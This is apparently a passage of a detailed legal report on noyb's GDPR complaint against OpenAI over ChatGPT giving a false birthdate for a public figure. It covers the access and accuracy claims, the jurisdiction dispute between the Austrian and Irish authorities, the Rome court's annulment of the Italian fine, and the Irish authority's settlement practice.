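OpenAI could also have asked ChatGPT some standard questions about the complainant and sent him the answers. Article 15 does not clearly require this, since it gives access to data a controller already processes, not to new data it could generate. The search would take work, but the complainant could have helped by specifying which topics or periods interested him.

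The Canadian regulators found that OpenAI was not doing enough to give people access to their personal information, as Canadian law requires. They accepted that unstructured data make this difficult, but gave weight to OpenAI's choice to collect so much personal information without adequate limits. An EU authority could reason similarly, although no GDPR rule makes a company's Article 15 duties grow with the amount of data it collects.

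Lukasz Olejnik, a privacy researcher who made a separate complaint, also had trouble with his access request. He wanted to know what data OpenAI held about him and how it had obtained them, but he reports that OpenAI at one point tried to comply by blocking ChatGPT from generating data about him. By contrast, OpenAI refused to block anything when noyb's complainant asked it to remove the birthdate.

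### Whether the two claims fit together

noyb's claims are in some tension. If ChatGPT made up the birthdate while answering, OpenAI had no earlier record of it and no source to disclose. If OpenAI did have the date in its training data, the access claim becomes stronger, but then ChatGPT may have repeated somebody else's mistake.

The accuracy and access claims are compatible if they concern different data. The accuracy claim is about ChatGPT's answers. The GDPR's definition of processing includes disclosing data and making them available, so it covers a date that ChatGPT shows to a user, even if ChatGPT has only just generated it. The access claim is mainly about the training text, which OpenAI stores separately from the model. Whether the public figure can see what that text says about him therefore does not depend on whether the model contains personal data.

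ChatGPT normally saves conversations in the user's history, so the false birthdates may still be in the accounts of people who asked for them. If the complainant asked while logged in, his own account data may have included one. He would have had more difficulty getting copies of other users' conversations, because Article 15(4) protects the rights of others.

The complainant's right to learn the source of the date is limited to "any available information". If ChatGPT invented the date, OpenAI could have met that part of the request by telling him so. According to noyb, OpenAI did not do this in its letter of February 2024.

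## How the authorities in Vienna and Dublin have handled the case

noyb wanted the Austrian authority to decide the case and asked it not to apply the rule that would send the complaint to Ireland. The DSB spent four months on the complaint, partly in an attempt to settle it, and then concluded that the case was not Austria's alone. The Irish Data Protection Commission (DPC) has been handling it since at least January 2025. noyb had reported no ruling by late October 2026.

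### Why an Austrian complaint can end up in Ireland

ChatGPT answers questions about people all over Europe, so the authority in any EU country could have a reason to investigate it. Under the GDPR's one-stop-shop, the lead authority for such cross-border cases is the one in the country where the company has its main or only EU establishment. It investigates and drafts a decision, to which the other authorities concerned can object. The EDPB settles any remaining disagreement.

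People can still complain to the authority in their own country, which forwards the complaint and passes messages between the complainant and the lead authority. According to the Data Protection Commission's *Annual Report 2025*, 67 per cent of the cross-border complaints it has handled as lead authority since May 2018 arrived this way.

A company with no EU establishment cannot use the one-stop-shop, so each national authority can act against it separately. OpenAI had no EU establishment when it launched ChatGPT in November 2022. It founded its Irish subsidiary in March 2023, but the DPC did not formally recognise the subsidiary as OpenAI's EU establishment until 15 February 2024. By then OpenAI had already answered the complainant's request, and noyb filed the complaint ten weeks after the recognition.

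### noyb's argument for staying in Vienna

noyb directed the complaint at OpenAI's American company because, it argued, that company makes the decisions about ChatGPT. It also argued that if the American and Irish companies are joint controllers, the complainant may choose which of them to pursue.

The first argument has good support. Two days before the DPC recognised OpenAI's subsidiary, the EDPB adopted Opinion 04/2024 on what counts as a main establishment. A company's European headquarters qualifies only if it decides why and how the company processes personal data and has the power to carry out those decisions. A company that makes these decisions outside the EU has no main establishment in the EU and cannot use the one-stop-shop. The French authority had reasoned similarly in January 2019, when it fined Google €50 million even though Google had its European headquarters in Dublin.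 Olejnik cited timing and the French approach to explain why he had not lodged his own ChatGPT complaint in Ireland.

The wording of the GDPR is less helpful to noyb. Its definition of a main establishment covers controllers with establishments in more than one EU country. But Article 56 also lets the authority for a controller's *single* establishment take the lead, and the GDPR does not expressly make that depend on where the controller makes its decisions. If the Irish company was OpenAI's only EU establishment, showing that the important decisions came from San Francisco may not be enough for noyb.

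The joint-controller argument rests on Article 26(3), which lets people exercise their rights against each joint controller. That provision determines whom the complainant can hold responsible, but not which authority should hear his complaint. noyb can cite 2023 EDPB guidance that joint controllers cannot share a main establishment. Still, if naming the American parent were always enough to avoid the one-stop-shop, the mechanism would hardly apply to American technology companies.

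On 23 May 2024, less than four weeks after the filing, the DSB announced that it would send the complaint to Ireland if conciliation failed, because OpenAI had its main establishment there. This account comes from the case log of noyb, a party to the case. The log's entries are only a line or two long and do not give the DSB's full reasoning.

### The proceedings in Vienna

The DSB asked noyb on 2 May 2024 to add to its submissions, and on 23 May it attempted conciliation with OpenAI. On 13 June it asked noyb to clarify its request not to apply the one-stop-shop. OpenAI sent the complainant a further reply to the access request on 22 June, but noyb considered it incomplete.

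On 22 July the DSB sent noyb a notice on settlement and gave it two weeks to object. Austria's data protection act allows a company to remedy an alleged breach while the case is pending. The DSB can then close the case informally unless the complainant explains why the breach continues. The notice was probably a step in this procedure. But OpenAI's June reply could at most have settled the access claim, and noyb logged no action by OpenAI on the false birthdate.

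On the same day, the DSB barred noyb from inspecting a letter that OpenAI had sent to the authority, although noyb says the DSB had already sent it the full document. Without the letter, noyb could have struggled to explain why the dispute was not settled. On 2 August the DSB confirmed that the letter was not confidential, and noyb filed its response on 5 August, two weeks after the notice.

On 6 September 2024, Austria's data protection authority (DSB) found that Austria did not have sole jurisdiction, but it did not close the case. On 20 January 2025, almost nine months after noyb filed the complaint, Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) moved it to one of its complaint-handling units. The DPC does this at the start of its examination, once it has established that a complaint concerns the person's own data, that there may have been an infringement and that it is the right authority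 to examine it.

noyb's log had no later entry in December 2025. On 26 October 2026, the list of AI cases kept by noyb showed the complaint as pending, almost two and a half years after the filing. The list names only the DSB as the authority, but this is weak evidence that the case has returned to Vienna. The list isn't complete, since it leaves out noyb's other complaint against OpenAI.

### The other OpenAI cases in Ireland

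noyb's other complaint concerns Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian whom ChatGPT falsely accused of murdering two children and trying to kill a third. noyb filed it with Norway's authority on 20 March 2025. As in the birthdate complaint, it named OpenAI's American company as controller and relied on the accuracy principle. Norway is outside the EU but applies the GDPR as a member of the European Economic Area. According to noyb, the DPC had become the lead authority by 30 June.

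noyb wants the authority to make OpenAI remove the false story and train its model further so that it stops producing such errors. The complaint was still pending ten months after the filing. It may be an easier case for the DPC to decide against OpenAI, because Holmen is a private person and the accusation is far more damaging than a wrong birthday. A decision on what the accuracy principle requires of ChatGPT would probably help the Austrian complainant as well.

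The DPC also has the Garante's file on accuracy, the only alleged breach that the Garante regarded as continuing. The Garante handled the breaches it considered finished itself, and in November 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million for them and ordered a six-month information campaign in the Italian media.

### The Rome judgment

On 18 March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026), a court of first instance, annulled the Garante's decision. The court accepted the first of OpenAI's ten grounds of appeal, that the Garante was no longer competent, and did not examine the others. It therefore did not decide whether OpenAI had broken the GDPR.

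The dispute depended on a 2019 EDPB opinion about companies that establish themselves in the EU while a case against them is running. The EDPB advised that any pending case should move to the new lead authority unless an authority has already made a final decision. The Garante argued that this applied only to continuing breaches, because the EDPB had written that the questions before it "mainly" concerned such breaches.

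The court replied that "mainly" does not mean "only". A company is simply more likely to move during a long breach than a short one. The court also objected that under the Garante's approach, an authority would have to examine a breach before knowing whether it was competent to do so. Different authorities could also end up handling different parts of the same case, as had happened here. Other national authorities had handed their OpenAI files to the DPC after February 2024.

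In *Establish, Then Escape?*, the legal scholars Christakis and Monga (2026) found this unconvincing because the court had taken competence away from the Garante without showing that the DPC had gained it. A lead authority's competence comes from the company's establishment in its country, and OpenAI had no recognised establishment in Ireland when it launched ChatGPT. Perhaps no authority can now punish breaches that ended before February 2024. They suggested that the EU Court of Justice may need to settle the question.

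PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed*, published in June 2026, noted that Italy's Garante per la protezione dei dati personali could still appeal the judgment to the country's supreme court. The Garante has taken the annulled decision off its website but describes the removal as temporary.

noyb's complaint is less exposed to this possible gap in enforcement. On noyb's account, OpenAI had still not given the complainant full access in June 2024, and the accuracy breach continues for as long as OpenAI takes no reasonable steps against the false birthdates. The clearest exception is the timing of OpenAI's first reply. If that was late, the delay was over eight days before the DPC recognised the Irish company.

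However, the judgment weakens noyb's argument for keeping the case in Vienna. The court treated the DPC's recognition of the Irish company as sufficient and did not examine whether the company made any decisions about ChatGPT. If that recognition was enough to remove a case from the Garante, which had begun investigating in March 2023, it is hard to see why the DSB should keep a case that noyb filed later.

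The judgment does not bind Austrian authorities, though, and the court had little occasion to consider noyb's main point, that OpenAI's decisions were made in San Francisco. OpenAI had no reason to argue this, and the Garante, which had accepted that the DPC had been the lead authority since February 2024, did not press it either.

The court annulled the Garante's entire decision, including the part that sent the accuracy file to Ireland. But it did so because it found that the whole case belonged in Ireland, so the DPC can presumably keep the file.

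### How the DPC deals with complaints

Most cross-border complaints to the Data Protection Commission (DPC) end without a ruling. In 2025 the DPC received 315 valid ones about companies for which it is the lead authority, and concluded 208. It reported an amicable resolution in 163 of these, or 78 per cent, and rejected or dismissed 34. It also made ten final decisions that year, including domestic cases and inquiries it had opened itself, but none concerned OpenAI.

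Under Irish law, the DPC must first assess whether the two sides are likely to reach an amicable resolution within a reasonable time. If so, it can help them reach one. If they settle, the law treats the complaint as withdrawn, and the DPC makes no finding on whether the company broke the GDPR.

The Dutch access complaint against OpenAI ended in this way after 19 months. The Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution* shows where the time went:

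| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 4 October 2023 | The person complains to the Dutch authority |
| 2 April 2024 | The Dutch authority transfers the complaint to the DPC |
| 25 September 2024 | The DPC asks OpenAI to address the complaint |
| 16 October 2024 | OpenAI replies to the person |
| 4 November 2024 | OpenAI replies to the person's remaining objections |
| 1 April 2025 | The DPC tells the Dutch authority that it considers the complaint resolved |
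| 9 May 2025 | The DPC records the resolution |

The authorities took almost a year to ask OpenAI for a reply, which it gave three weeks later. Ireland's Data Protection Commission nevertheless sought a settlement partly because it said this would vindicate the person's rights "swiftly". It also reasoned that such disputes have an obvious solution if the company is willing to cooperate.

The Data Protection Commission argues that amicable resolution is often the best outcome for the individual, especially where there is little risk or the dispute began with a misunderstanding. This is reasonable for many complaints, since somebody who only wants a copy of their data may gain nothing from waiting years for a formal decision.

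A settlement with OpenAI, however, would help only the person who complained, not the other people for whom ChatGPT invents birthdates. It also would not show other companies what the law requires. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, objected in 2023 to the DPC's use of settlements for repeat offenders and for problems likely to affect many people. A language model's false statements about individuals are likely to affect many people.

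noyb is unlikely to let its case lapse through silence, as the Dutch complainant did. The greater risk to its test case is that OpenAI gives the complainant what he asked for. OpenAI has told the Canadian regulators that it can now block specific details about a public figure. If it used that tool for the false birthdate and sent him a fuller access reply, the DPC might well consider the dispute resolved. The complainant would benefit, but the legal questions would remain open.

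If the DPC rules on accuracy, its general guidance favours the complainant. The right to rectification applies in particular to matters of fact, which the DPC defines as information that can be objectively proven true or false, and a birthdate fits that definition. The DPC also says that an organisation that cannot correct data directly may sometimes add a supplementary statement instead. OpenAI might argue that its general warnings serve as such a statement, but they do not mention the complainant's birthdate.

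noyb has reason to expect a long wait. In January 2025 the EU General Court ruled against the DPC in a dispute over how far it had to investigate noyb complaints about Meta, which dated from the GDPR's first day of application in May 2018. noyb has also said that only 0.6 per cent of the DPC's fines against major companies were ever collected, according to PPC Land. That figure says less about the DPC's own efforts than it seems to, because an Irish court must confirm a fine before the DPC can collect it, and companies often appeal.

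The Data Protection Commission (DPC) has recently acted faster on AI, but by negotiating with companies. On 4 December 2026, it announced in *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalized intelligence tools* (2026) that several companies had dropped plans to train models on people's private messages after weeks of talks. The statement does not name the companies or address false information about individuals.

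### Changes to the rules

In November 2025 the EU adopted Regulation 2025/2518 on GDPR procedure, but it applies only from 2 April 2027, so it is unlikely to help the complainant. It gives authorities 15 months for an ordinary cross-border investigation and 12 for a simple one, with up to 12 more for the most complex. If the 15-month limit had applied to the DPC from January 2025, when it moved noyb's complaint to a complaint-handling unit, it would have expired in April 2026. The regulation also lets an authority close a complaint early if the company has ended the alleged infringement and the complainant does not object.

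In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. One change would make it easier for companies to justify training AI on personal data. This would hardly affect the case, because noyb's complaint does not challenge OpenAI's legal basis for training. Another change would narrow the definition of personal data, so that information counts as personal only for organisations that can reasonably identify the person. That might matter for OpenAI's unstructured training data, but much less for a ChatGPT answer that names the complainant.

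The Commission's proposed change to the right of access would let a company refuse a request, or charge for it, if the person was abusing the right for purposes other than protecting their data. OpenAI might argue that the founder of a litigation group made his request to bring a test case. He could answer that he also asked OpenAI to erase a false statement about himself, which is a data protection purpose. In any case, a new rule would not normally justify an incomplete reply from February 2024.

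EU governments were still negotiating these changes in autumn 2026, with Ireland chairing the talks. noyb's *AI* (2026), an article on a leaked document, accused the Irish presidency of proposing to put AI companies' profits ahead of Europeans' fundamental rights.
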